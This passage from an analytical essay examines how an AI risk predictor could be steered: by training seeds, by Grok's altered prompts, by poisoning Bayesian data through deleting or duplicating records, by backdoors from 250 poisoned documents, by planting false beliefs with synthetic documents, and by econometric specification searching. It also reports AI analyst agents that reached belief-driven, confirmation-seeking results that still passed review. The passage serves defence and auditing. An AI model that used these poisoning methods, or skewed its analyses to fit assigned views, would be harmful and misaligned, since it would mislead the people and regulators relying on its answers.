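| Deployment instructions | Operator of the surrounding software | Prompt history and query logs | Not if the test omits the instructions |

### Networks with equal test scores

Networks can score equally well on held-out data and still behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training process underspecified if it could return many such networks. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and then ran stress tests that measured performance on particular subgroups, on data altered in a known way, or on matched inputs that differed in one respect.

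"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports evidence of underspecification in every application it examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Among networks with equivalent held-out scores, some did well on a stress test and others did badly.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar fault, in which the training data themselves favour a misleading pattern. In one earlier case, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks did help to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so other networks trained on the same images would tend to rely on them too. In an underspecified process, the data do not favour one pattern over another, and an arbitrary choice determines which one the network learns. The results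 also suggested that a developer can make a network behave better on the stress tests without lowering its held-out score. A developer might also be able to make it behave worse deliberately without lowering that score.

More recent studies of language models have had mixed results. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models' next-word predictions differed when only the seed changed. The differences shrank early in training and then grew. In larger models they slowly shrank again, but in smaller models they did not. The models agreed more reliably on common words and grammatical words than on rare words and words that carry most of the content, which a contested technical question is likely to depend on.

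Other results suggest that the seed usually matters little. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) found highly consistent training behaviour, apart from some outlying runs, across 50 training runs covering five model sizes of up to 410 million parameters. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 configurations. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and 90% of the gaps were no larger than 0.16. The few phenomena with larger gaps tended to be ones the models had learned less well.

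These studies mostly measured skills learned from the training data, whereas steering depends on questions the data leave open. Averages can also hide disagreements about individual questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) describes two fine-tuned copies of a model that are both 60% accurate but make the same prediction only 20% of the time. An auditor who compared only their accuracy scores would find no difference between them. This is the smallest overlap possible at that accuracy, which suggests the example is extreme rather than typical.

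Models that behave similarly can also differ internally. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined small models that learned to interpret ambiguous words at about the same rate under different seeds. The attention heads most responsible, components that combine information from different words, were in different layers. This makes steering harder to find by inspecting the parameters.

Outsiders can rarely measure this variation for a commercial model because, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges, alternative seeds and intermediate versions are unavailable for most models. Often only the developer, who also decides which version to release, can find out how much an answer depends on the seed. The variation in these studies arose by chance, so it does not show how far a developer could shift an answer by searching for a favourable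 network.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

The clearest documented changes of this kind involve Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to users of the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so when a user asked for a baseball player's statistics, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar reply to a question about another player's salary.

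The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. Platformer reported that xAI ignored journalists' questions for more than a day. The company then said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. In the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its review process and that it would add further checks. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

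The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an earlier incident that February. The company has since published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Outsiders can now look for changes to the prompts, provided that the published text is what the chatbot actually uses, but they cannot detect changes made during training this way.

Reading a prompt may not reveal its effects, either. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI attributed this to an update that had unintentionally restored old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. One instruction was not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. Neither mentioned Jews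 or Hitler. xAI said it had to run experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find the lines responsible. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody intended the result, but someone who did could have used equally indirect wording.

People discovered the May and July changes because Grok's public replies were conspicuous, and the May replies were often unrelated to the question. If an instruction had affected only answers about South African farms, it would have been easier to mistake those answers for Grok's usual ones.

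The number of cases that people noticed is therefore weak evidence of how many they missed. If people notice nearly every unauthorised change, the February and May incidents may be almost the only ones, but if they notice one in a hundred, two known cases would suggest about two hundred in total. Nobody knows the detection rate. It is probably lower for a guardrail than for Grok, because a guardrail sends its risk estimates to other software, whereas thousands of people can read Grok's posts.

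## Poisoning the text and data a predictor learns from

Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training records to change what a system learns. Someone who cannot change a predictor's code or instructions may still be able to poison its training data. In a Bayesian predictor, poisoning can have exactly the same effect on the answers as changing the prior.

### Records that act like a prior

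Suppose a predictor estimates how often a reactor's safety valve sticks. A standard prior for an unknown rate is the beta distribution, which has two settings, a and b. It gives a rate θ a density proportional to

θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1).

If the valve sticks in s tests and works in f tests, the likelihood of θ is proportional to θ^s × (1 − θ)^f. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives another beta distribution, with settings a + s and b + f. The predicted probability that the valve sticks in the next test is then

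(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

Since *a* is added to *s*, and *b* to *f*, the prior works like a record of *a* earlier failures and *b* earlier successes that nobody observed. Setting both to 1 makes every failure rate equally likely before any tests. If the valve then sticks in 4 of 10 tests, the predictor's answer is 5/12, or 42%. Adding 88 invented successes to the data lowers it to 5/100, or 5%. A designer could get the same 5% from the ten real tests by setting *b* to 89.

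An auditor can expose the altered setting by rerunning the predictor with a baseline prior, because the answer returns to 42%. The rerun won't reveal the invented tests, because the baseline predictor learns from them too, so the auditor would have to look for those in the data.

Prior and data can stand in for each other in other Bayesian models as well. Let L(i) be the probability that a hypothesis gives to record i, and let w(i) be the number of copies of that record left after tampering, so that 0 means deleted and 2 means duplicated. The posterior weight of the hypothesis is proportional to

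prior × product of L(i)^w(i),

which is the same as

[prior × product of L(i)^(w(i) − 1)] × product of L(i).

The last product is the likelihood of the original data, so the expression in square brackets acts as a new prior. Deleting and duplicating records therefore gives the same posterior as leaving the data alone and using that prior. The exception is deleting a record that had refuted a hypothesis. This can bring the hypothesis back, which no prior can do because the hypothesis has zero likelihood on the original data.

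An attacker cannot imitate some changes to the prior using only genuine records. In the bacterium example, T1 (the release is harmless) and T2 (it does harm) give every trial at up to 1 gram the same probability, so deleting or duplicating those trials leaves the odds between them even. To shift the odds, an attacker would have to invent trials at higher densities. If half of all plots treated at 10 grams would show damage under T2 and none would under T1, each invented undamaged plot doubles the odds in favour of T1. Seven such plots lower the probability of harm from 50% to 0.8%, slightly further than the 99-to-1 prior did.

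### Deleting and duplicating genuine records

An attacker who invents records risks someone discovering that the events never happened. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) studies an attacker who only deletes and duplicates true records. The attacker knows the data and the statistical model, and the analyst does not suspect tampering. The attacker chooses a target posterior and tries to bring the analyst's posterior as close to it as possible with a limited number of changes.

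In their simulation, the analyst fitted a straight line to 100 points, and the attacker removed or duplicated points to move the estimated slope from about 0.3 to zero without disturbing the other estimates. Twenty changes were enough to make the posterior overlap substantially with the target, and with 30 the average slope almost matched it. Changing the points with the most influence on the slope worked best, and noisy data were easier to manipulate.

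The attack also worked on a model of Boston house prices based on 404 real records. Changing about 7% of the records reduced the coefficient for the number of rooms from 3.2 to 0.8, while the coefficient for the age of the house hardly changed. When Carreau and colleagues repeated the attack on a model with a different prior, it selected similar records to change. They conclude that an attacker with plenty of data may not need to know the analyst's prior.

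Far fewer changes were enough to flip the result of a trial of small business loans in Mexico. The trial covered 16,560 businesses, and the estimated effect of the loans on profit was −4.71, with a 95% interval that included zero. After 20 deletions and duplications, equal to 0.12% of the data, the estimate was 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker could have reversed a decision on that basis. The original data did not establish whether the effect was positive or negative, which probably helps explain why so few changes could change its sign. The attack also noticeably changed the estimated spread of profits, so it might have been detectable.

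*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) describes attacks that target a single estimate or decision without specifying the rest of the posterior. This narrower aim makes the attack more effective but causes more side effects. In a simulation with 200 points and two correlated variables, the attacker wanted to move the first coefficient from 2 to 0. With 100 changes to the data, the narrow attack succeeded, but it also moved the second coefficient from about −0.8 to 0.7. An attack that tried to preserve the rest of the posterior left the second coefficient near −0.6 but moved the first only to 0.5. An attacker could also target the uncertainty alone, for example to make a settled question look open. In one test, the variance of an estimate grew more than tenfold while its average stayed close to the original.

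The soil-sample example used only deletion. In 152 samples from the banks of the river Meuse, frequent flooding was associated with more zinc (coefficient 0.42, 95% interval 0.18 to 0.66). Deleting 20 samples reduced the coefficient to 0.05, with an interval that included zero. The deleted samples were spread along the river and were not just the obvious outliers. Deleting the 20 samples that individually gave the most support to a flooding effect worked much less well, so an auditor who looked only for missing extreme values could overlook the attack.

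Naveiro and colleagues targeted a decision that, like a guardrail, compares an expected harm with a fixed threshold. A regulator uses measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota to decide whether a new home needs work to reduce radon, a radioactive gas. The work costs 2,000, and the regulator requires it if the expected health cost of doing nothing is higher. For a home in Lake County, the expected cost was 2,188. Deleting seven homes from the data, all in other counties, reduced it to 1,976 and reversed the decision. The deletions could affect Lake County because the model uses data from every county to estimate what they have in common. The researchers chose Lake County because its expected cost was only slightly above the threshold, so most decisions would probably be harder to reverse.

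These attackers know the data, the prior and the likelihood, and in the radon case they also know how the regulator values the outcomes. An insider at the developer is more likely to know all this than an outside supplier. The attacks also require repeated sampling from the posterior, which takes a lot of computation for large models, and nobody in these studies tried them on a predictor that learns from billions of records. A defender can use the same calculation to find how few deletions would reverse a decision. If a guardrail allows an action only because of seven records, that decision is worth reviewing regardless of who collected them.

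### Triggered behaviour in language models

More people can attack a predictor that learns from public text, since anyone can publish a web page. Much of the research on poisoned text concerns backdoors, in which a model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in its input.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much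 clean text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison. In these experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. The pattern was the same when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when the researchers poisoned a chatbot's fine-tuning data so that it would comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

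The trigger in the 250 documents was a phrase that the clean text gave the model no reason to associate with anything, so additional clean text contained no evidence against the planted pattern. Evidence for and against a scientific hypothesis does accumulate, so the proportion of poisoned data matters, and the result does not show that 250 documents can change what a large model predicts about one. In the valve example, 88 invented successes were enough to bring the predicted chance of sticking down to 5% against ten real tests. If the valve had stuck in 4,000 of 10,000 real tests, it would take about 70,000.

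The clean training text contains almost as little about an obscure question as it did about the trigger, so a small, fixed number of poisoned documents might be enough to change the answer, however large the training set grows. This is a conjecture that Souly and colleagues did not test. A backdoor could also steer a predictor directly if its trigger were a phrase that normally appears in questions about one product. Answers on all other topics would stay accurate, so general tests would not reveal the problem.

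### False beliefs from synthetic documents

Attempts to make a model accept a false statement are more relevant to steering. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on documents that another model had written as if a false statement were true. They did this for 24 false statements, ranging from invented news to an inverse cube law of gravity. In most experiments, they trained the model on 40,000 such documents about one statement, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

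Besides repeating the false statement, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F, applied the false figure in related tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Most of the planted beliefs persisted after a warning that the model's training had included something false, and after four rounds of argument with a second model. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. For the most plausible statements, even a classifier trained on the model's internal activity could not distinguish the planted beliefs from true ones.

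The false beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the less plausible ones needed more. The probability the original model gave the false answer explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well the belief took hold, as expected if the model's leanings acted as a prior that the documents had to overcome. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

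This pattern is worrying because the questions most open to steering are those on which informed people find several answers plausible, and a planted belief would be easiest to implant on those questions. But the document counts do not transfer directly to pretraining. Half of the fine-tuning documents were about the false statement, whereas an outsider's pages would be scattered among billions of others. The statements were also mostly isolated facts. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to implant larger systems of connected beliefs, which a scientific hypothesis may more closely resemble.

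Researchers disagree about whether such a model believes anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a model trained on synthetic documents may be playing a role, or may accept the statement only in some contexts. A guardrail uses only the model's output, so it matters little whether the model is playing a role. Context matters more, because a belief the model expresses in conversation might not affect the probabilities it gives when another program queries it.

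Beliefs from the prompt seem to be weaker than beliefs from training. Slocum and colleagues found that a model told a falsehood in its instructions often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports on models trained to accept whatever facts their prompt lists. These models held the false beliefs more firmly than a model that was only prompted, but still gave them up in longer conversations, unlike models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. Arguing with a predictor may therefore expose an altered prompt more readily than poisoned training data.

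Medicine is an obvious setting for this kind of harm. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, researchers often share clinical language models and adapt them for tasks such as summarising patient notes. A claim about a drug planted in one model's training text could therefore reach hospitals that never saw that text.

### What recording text as claims can block

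Contextualization, the step in Scientist AI that records most text as somebody's claim, directly addresses this problem. Pages asserting that a bacterium is harmless would then be evidence only that somebody wrote them. In the 2026 specification, Bengio and colleagues also expect the source details in each record to let the predictor give more weight to reliable sources.

Nobody has yet published a test of this defence against planted text. The nearest evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who rewrote their synthetic documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none. The planted beliefs were about equally strong in each case. Ordinary training therefore did not teach the model to discount claims from doubtful sources in this setting, and contextualization would have to teach it to do so.

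How well poisoning works depends on what the predictor assumes about the sources. Suppose every page on the bacterium says that the release is harmless, and T1 and T2 start at even odds. An independent writer would say so with 80% probability if T1 were true and 40% if T2 were. If one party had coordinated the pages, they would all say so whether T1 or T2 were true. The table gives the predicted probability of harm for three prior probabilities of coordination.

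| Pages that agree | Coordination ruled out | One in a million | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.009% | 32% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 50% | 50% |

If the predictor's hypotheses include coordination, enough identical claims will make coordination the more likely explanation, because a hundred independent writers would hardly ever agree so completely. The predictor then gives the pages almost no weight, and its answer returns to 50%. A smaller campaign can still succeed if the prior for coordination is very low, in which case twenty pages reduce the predicted probability of harm to less than 0.01%. A campaign that included some disagreement would also be harder to recognise. This defence therefore depends on the prior for coordination, and a designer could steer the answer by setting that prior too low.

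The specification does not guarantee that the predictor will consider coordination, because the only explanation the Explainer must propose for a claim is that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues also expect the predictor to favour a single fact that explains claims from many sources, which helps when the sources are independent. But if one author plants a hundred pages saying that the release is harmless, "the release is harmless" is a short explanation of them all, and a predictor that never considers a common author has no competing explanation.

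Source information helps only if it is accurate. An attacker who publishes under many names, or under the name of a respected laboratory, corrupts the evidence the predictor would use to judge how reliable a source is. Fabricated measurements are a greater danger. The seven invented plots in the earlier example would have their full effect if the system recorded them as facts rather than as someone's report.

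Contextualization offers no direct protection against deletion. After the attacker removed seven homes from the radon survey, every remaining record was true, and a perfect labeller would have labelled each one correctly. However, the specification treats the selection of statements for the dataset as a separate source of uncertainty. A predictor with a suitable prior could therefore allow for the possibility that a company publishes only favourable studies, but it could still only estimate what the missing studies contained.

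A corrupted labeller would undo much of the protection, since it could label planted claims as facts. The specification describes labelling as an automated process. If developers used a language model for it, that model would also have learned from public text, which somebody could have poisoned in advance. The overall error rate might not reveal the corruption. Suppose a billion records contain a thousand wrong labels. Honest mistakes would be scattered over many topics and have little effect on any one answer. A corrupted labeller could put all thousand among the 10,000 records that bear on one product without changing the overall error rate.

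An auditor who checked 10,000 labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would have only about a 1% chance of finding a wrong one. An auditor who checked 50 labels from the records about that product would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one, provided the developer had kept the original sources to compare them with.

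## Searching for the wanted result in econometrics

Economists worried about a version of this problem long before anyone proposed an AI predictor. To find out whether one thing affects another, they often run a regression, which finds the equation that best predicts an outcome from a list of variables. The coefficient on each variable estimates how much the outcome changes when that variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Economic theory rarely settles which variables to include, so an analyst can run many defensible regressions on the same data and publish the one whose result they like best.

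### Specification searching

The economist Edward Leamer's book *Specification Searches* (1978) distinguishes six varieties of this practice. His paper *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983) describes economists fitting perhaps thousands of equations at a computer terminal and reporting the one or few they find pleasing. He accepts that they often mean well. An economist who expects a positive coefficient and gets a negative one may add a variable that turns it positive, and sincerely believe the second equation is better. But the usual measures of statistical uncertainty assume that the analyst did not choose the equation by looking at its results.

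Leamer illustrates the underlying difficulty with a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost, and credits the droppings. A second farmer credits the shade. The two hypotheses are observationally equivalent on the available data. In Leamer's notation, the total uncertainty about an effect is

S + M,

where S is the variance due to sampling and M is the variance due to possible bias, such as the bias from leaving shade out of the equation. S shrinks as data accumulate. M stays the same because the data contain no information about the size of the bias, and the analyst has to choose it from prior knowledge.

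He proposed that researchers report how an estimate changes across a wide set of assumptions, rather than report a single estimate. He called an inference fragile if minor changes in the assumptions could reverse it.

### Capital punishment and murder

Leamer's example used murder rates in 44 American states in 1950, 35 of which carried out executions. He took it from work by his student Walter McManus, who published a separate paper on the same question in 1985. A regression with every variable included gave an estimate of 13 murders prevented per additional execution, with a standard error of 7.

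Leamer then imagined five analysts with different beliefs about why people commit murder. Each one always keeps the variables they consider important in the equation and treats the rest as doubtful. The punishment variables include the probabilities of conviction and execution and the time served in prison. The economic variables include income and unemployment, and the social ones include age and the urban share of the population. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates each analyst could obtain. A negative number means an execution prevents murders.

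| Analyst | Variables always kept | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye for an eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social | −17.32 | 4.10 |

The right winger and the rational maximizer can both report that executions deter murder, however the doubtful variables are treated. The bleeding heart could use the same data to report either that each execution prevents 25 murders or that it causes 12. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was too fragile to believe.

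The table is slightly weaker evidence of fragility than it looks. The last two analysts treat the probability of execution as a doubtful variable, so one of their permitted equations leaves it out and gives executions no effect. Their ranges therefore had to include zero, whatever the data were. The eye-for-an-eye range is better evidence because that analyst always keeps the probability of execution, but the range only just crosses zero.

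*Facts or Ideology* (2013), a meta-analysis of studies on the death penalty, describes the literature as inconclusive overall, even though individual authors keep claiming solid evidence in one direction or the other.

### Extreme bounds as a set of priors

Leamer's method is called extreme bounds analysis. In the version that Ross Levine and David Renelt applied to economic growth in 1992, the analyst follows these steps:

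1. Choose the variable to test and a few others that stay in every equation.
2. List the doubtful variables.
3. Run a regression for every combination of up to three doubtful variables.
4. For each regression, calculate the tested coefficient minus two standard errors and plus two standard errors.
5. Report the lowest and highest of these numbers, and call the result fragile if they have opposite signs.

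Dropping a variable amounts to adopting an extreme prior about it. Suppose a regression estimates the effect of fertilizer on yield, and the amount of light is the only doubtful variable. Give the coefficient on light a bell-curve prior centred on zero with variance v, and let s be the standard error of that coefficient in the full regression. If the prior says nothing about fertilizer and the noise level is known, the posterior estimate of fertilizer's effect is

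(1 − λ) × estimate without light + λ × estimate with light, where λ = v / (v + s²).

A variance of zero means certainty that light has no effect and gives the estimate without light, while a very large variance gives the estimate with light. If the two estimates are 5 and 2, every prior of this kind gives a posterior mean between them, and one with v equal to s² gives 3.5. The extreme bounds are therefore the ends of the range of posterior means that these priors allow.

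When several variables are doubtful, the set includes answers that an analyst could not get just by dropping variables. In his murder example, Leamer let each analyst combine the doubtful variables in any fixed proportions. One permitted equation might force the coefficient on the urban share to be exactly minus three times the coefficient on unemployment. The corresponding prior would put almost all its probability on that ratio, though no criminologist has any reason to believe it.

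McAleer, Pagan and Volker made this objection in 1985, in *What will take the con out of econometrics?*. They agreed that applied econometrics was in poor health but argued that the bounds come from "highly arbitrary restrictions" between the parameters. A working paper of the same name by McAleer and Pagan shows that the bounds are simply functions of a standard statistic for testing whether an analyst can drop a group of variables. For Leamer's version, with a known noise level,

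width of the range = √(W × D).

W measures the strength of the evidence against dropping all the doubtful variables together, and D is the amount by which keeping them increases the variance of the tested coefficient. Each irrelevant variable adds about 1 to W on average, so a long list of useless variables can widen the range considerably. Adding a doubtful variable can never narrow the range, because the analyst could always drop that variable.

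An analyst can therefore make a finding look fragile by lengthening the list of doubtful variables, or solid by moving variables from the doubtful group to the important one. McAleer and Pagan conclude that this arbitrariness exactly parallels the selective reporting that Leamer wanted to replace. *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis*, a reply to Leamer and McManus, applies Leamer's method to well-known models of demand, production, and investment in education and training to argue that the method is inherently flawed.

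### Four million growth regressions

Levine and Renelt found that almost all the reported causes of economic growth were fragile, although a link between growth and investment was robust. Some readers concluded that they had learned nothing from the literature. Sala-i-Martin (1997) replied in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* that the test was too strict, because a variable failed if even one regression gave it the wrong sign, and anyone who runs enough regressions will probably find one that does.

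According to his working paper, he tested 59 variables. Each regression included the tested variable, three fixed ones (income, life expectancy and primary school enrolment in 1960) and three of the remaining 58, which made 30,856 regressions for every variable tested. Only the Confucian share of the population passed the extreme bounds test, and it mostly served to identify the fast-growing economies of East Asia. The 58 variables that failed included some that were statistically significant in as many as 99% of their regressions and others that were significant in fewer than 1%.

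Sala-i-Martin instead measured how much of the distribution of each variable's estimates lay on one side of zero, weighting each regression by its likelihood. For 21 of the 59 variables, more than 95% of the distribution lay on one side. The weighting matches Bayesian averaging with equal prior weight on every equation, so his method replaces a set of priors with a single prior.

That prior reflects several of his choices. He allowed exactly three extra variables, partly because longer equations tend to fit better and would have received more weight, and partly because groups of six would have taken his computer about four years. He had collected the variables from published regressions in which they were significant, so earlier specification searches had probably influenced the list. He also warned that a variable partly caused by growth can fit well for the wrong reason, and that equations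 containing it could dominate the average.

Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argue that Leamer's diagnosis was correct but that his remedy was not necessarily the right one, according to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer's EconTalk Interview*. Many economists have since turned to natural experiments, in which an accident or a rule assigns a treatment almost at random. These experiments produce data that distinguish between the hypotheses, but they help less with an untried action such as releasing the bacterium.

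### Specification curves and many analysts

A specification curve shows the range of results without requiring a single prior over the equations. The researcher lists the defensible options at each step of an analysis, such as which measure to use and which observations to exclude, and runs every valid combination. A chart shows the estimates from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath, so readers can see which choices raise or lower the estimate. Multiverse analysis is a closely related method.

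Someone still has to choose the list of options. Many-analyst studies avoid this by giving the same dataset and question to independent teams. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams examined whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. In a study of immigration and social policy, 73 teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. These studies take a lot of work. One in finance, with 164 teams, took about 27 person-years, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). The variation between the teams' estimates was about as large as the sampling error expected in a single analysis.

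Disagreement between teams does not show that anyone was steering. Bertran and colleagues note that analysts' stated beliefs had little association with their results in the football and social-policy studies. But *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) describes a study of 42 teams whose results were associated with their stated views on immigration. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for the welfare state, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse.

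### AI agents that analyse one dataset

AI agents have made such experiments cheap and let researchers vary the analyst's beliefs. Miao and colleagues gave agents a short statement of belief and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 equations over ten rounds and chose one to report, at a cost of about $1.68 per analysis. On the immigration question, the average gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% of the gap between the human teams.

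The agents' results were almost identical at first. They diverged as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose which equation to report. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers had scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare.

Reviewing the finished work did little to expose this. Across four questions, 86% of the 160 reported analyses passed another AI system's check for major errors in method. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and 78% of these were approved by a majority of their reviewers. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication, but not the 99 equations the agent had discarded. An auditor judging whether one published prior is reasonable would likewise not see any priors that had been tried and discarded.

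Bertran and colleagues found a smaller effect of belief alone. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses on three datasets and fixed in advance the quantity the agents had to estimate. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed the conclusions only modestly. Telling agents to look for supporting results had a much larger effect. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions.

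Miao and colleagues found similar gaps even when they fixed the quantity in advance, so fixing it does not fully explain the difference between the studies. Their agents had to try 100 equations before choosing one, which may have given belief more chances to influence the result. Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor read the full record of each analysis, including the code and intermediate output. It rejected more than half of the analyses by agents told to seek confirmation, compared with about a fifth of the others. This narrowed the gap between results under the different instructions but did not remove it.

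Agents also disagree without any instruction to favour a side. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a language model's results could differ between runs with identical settings. Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and traced much of the disagreement to a few choices. For one question about trading volume, whether the agents counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variance. Written reviews by other agents hardly reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents five highly rated reports reduced it sharply, but mostly because the agents imitated them. Agreement among analysts who have seen the same examples is therefore weak evidence that an answer is robust.

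### Ranges for a predictor, and who declares the class

The economists' experience suggests that when the data cannot settle a query, a predictor should report the range of answers given by a declared class of priors, such as the contamination class. In the bacterium example, the answer depends on the prior odds between T1, under which the release is harmless, and T2, under which it does harm. If those odds are k to 1 in favour of T1, the probability of harm after the trials is 1/(1 + k). Publishing this formula would let readers apply their own odds.

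Publishing only a range leaves more room for steering. Suppose an auditor asks how far the answer moves when the prior odds change by up to a factor of 2 in either direction. Starting from the baseline's even odds, the probability of harm lies between 33% and 67%. A developer who starts from 99 to 1 in favour of T1 can report a range of 0.5% to 2%. Both ranges pass the same sensitivity test, but the second looks far more certain. The range of priors needs a centre that the developer did not choose. Otherwise, the test shows only whether the steered answer is stable.

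A class of priors can also be too wide. If it allows any odds, the range runs from 0% to 100%, and a competitor who wants to block the release could present this as proof that nobody knows anything. The economists' objection to absurd specifications applies here too. Whoever declares the class would have to explain why they included each extreme prior, as well as why they left others out.

Reporting what share of the priors gives each answer, as Sala-i-Martin did with equations, reduces the influence of a single extreme case but creates another way to steer. Suppose five of ten listed priors put the probability of harm below 1%. Adding ten slight variations on those five raises the share from 50% to 75% but hardly changes the range of answers. The m-value, a measure proposed by Miao and colleagues, also depends on which analyses are included. It is the probability, under a declared distribution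 over analyses, that another sound analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Their version uses the equations their agents tried, so someone who chose the agents' instructions could influence the measure.

Gao and Xiao divide the work among four agents, which could limit this influence. One agent lists the possible choices in a published study, and a second decides which are valid before anyone has calculated an estimate. A third runs the valid combinations, and a fourth checks the third's work. When they applied the procedure to ten published papers, five had reported that their findings were robust, but the papers' own data did not support this. Similarly, the people who decide which priors are reasonable for a predictor could do so without seeing what each prior implies about the release. This would be less effective if they could easily guess the implications,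 as anyone could with T1 and T2.

The list may also be incomplete. Leamer called this the horizon problem, because analysts have no formal way to know what lies beyond the assumptions they are considering. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from the agents' work in the study by Bertran and colleagues fell outside the fixed list used to classify them, and that one of these unlisted choices changed a conclusion. Similarly, a range over every possible split between T1 and T2 would still omit any harm that neither hypothesis describes.

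## Default assumptions for low doses in chemical and radiation regulation

A regulator who limits a chemical in drinking water has to set a single number, because a factory needs to know how much it may release, but the data rarely determine one. Toxicologists give animals large doses because a small dose would cause too few tumours to notice in a few hundred animals. The public may receive thousands of times less. A report from the UK's Food Standards Agency describes extrapolations many orders of magnitude below anything researchers have observed.

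US agencies bridge this gap with defaults, which are assumptions they announce in advance and apply to each case unless someone gives a good enough reason to depart from them. A default resembles a baseline prior because it publicly settles a choice that the data leave open.

### Four curves that fit the same tumours

Suppose researchers give three groups of 50 rats a daily dose of 25, 50 or 100 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight. Tumours appear in 8, 15 and 25 rats, and in none of the untreated rats. Toxicologists use several standard curves to relate dose to risk. The one-hit curve assumes that a single molecular event can start a tumour. The Weibull curve raises the dose to a power, so the risk can fall faster than the dose. The probit curve assumes that each animal has its own tolerance, and that the logarithms of the tolerances follow a bell curve. A fourth hypothesis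 is that the chemical has no effect below a threshold, here 5 milligrams per kilogram.

Write D for the dose divided by 100 milligrams, and Φ(z) for the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Four curves that fit these results are:

- one-hit: 1 − 2^(−D)
- Weibull: 1 − 2^(−D^1.2)
- probit: Φ(½ × log₂ D)
- threshold: 1 − 2^(−(D − 0.05)/0.95), or zero if D is below 0.05

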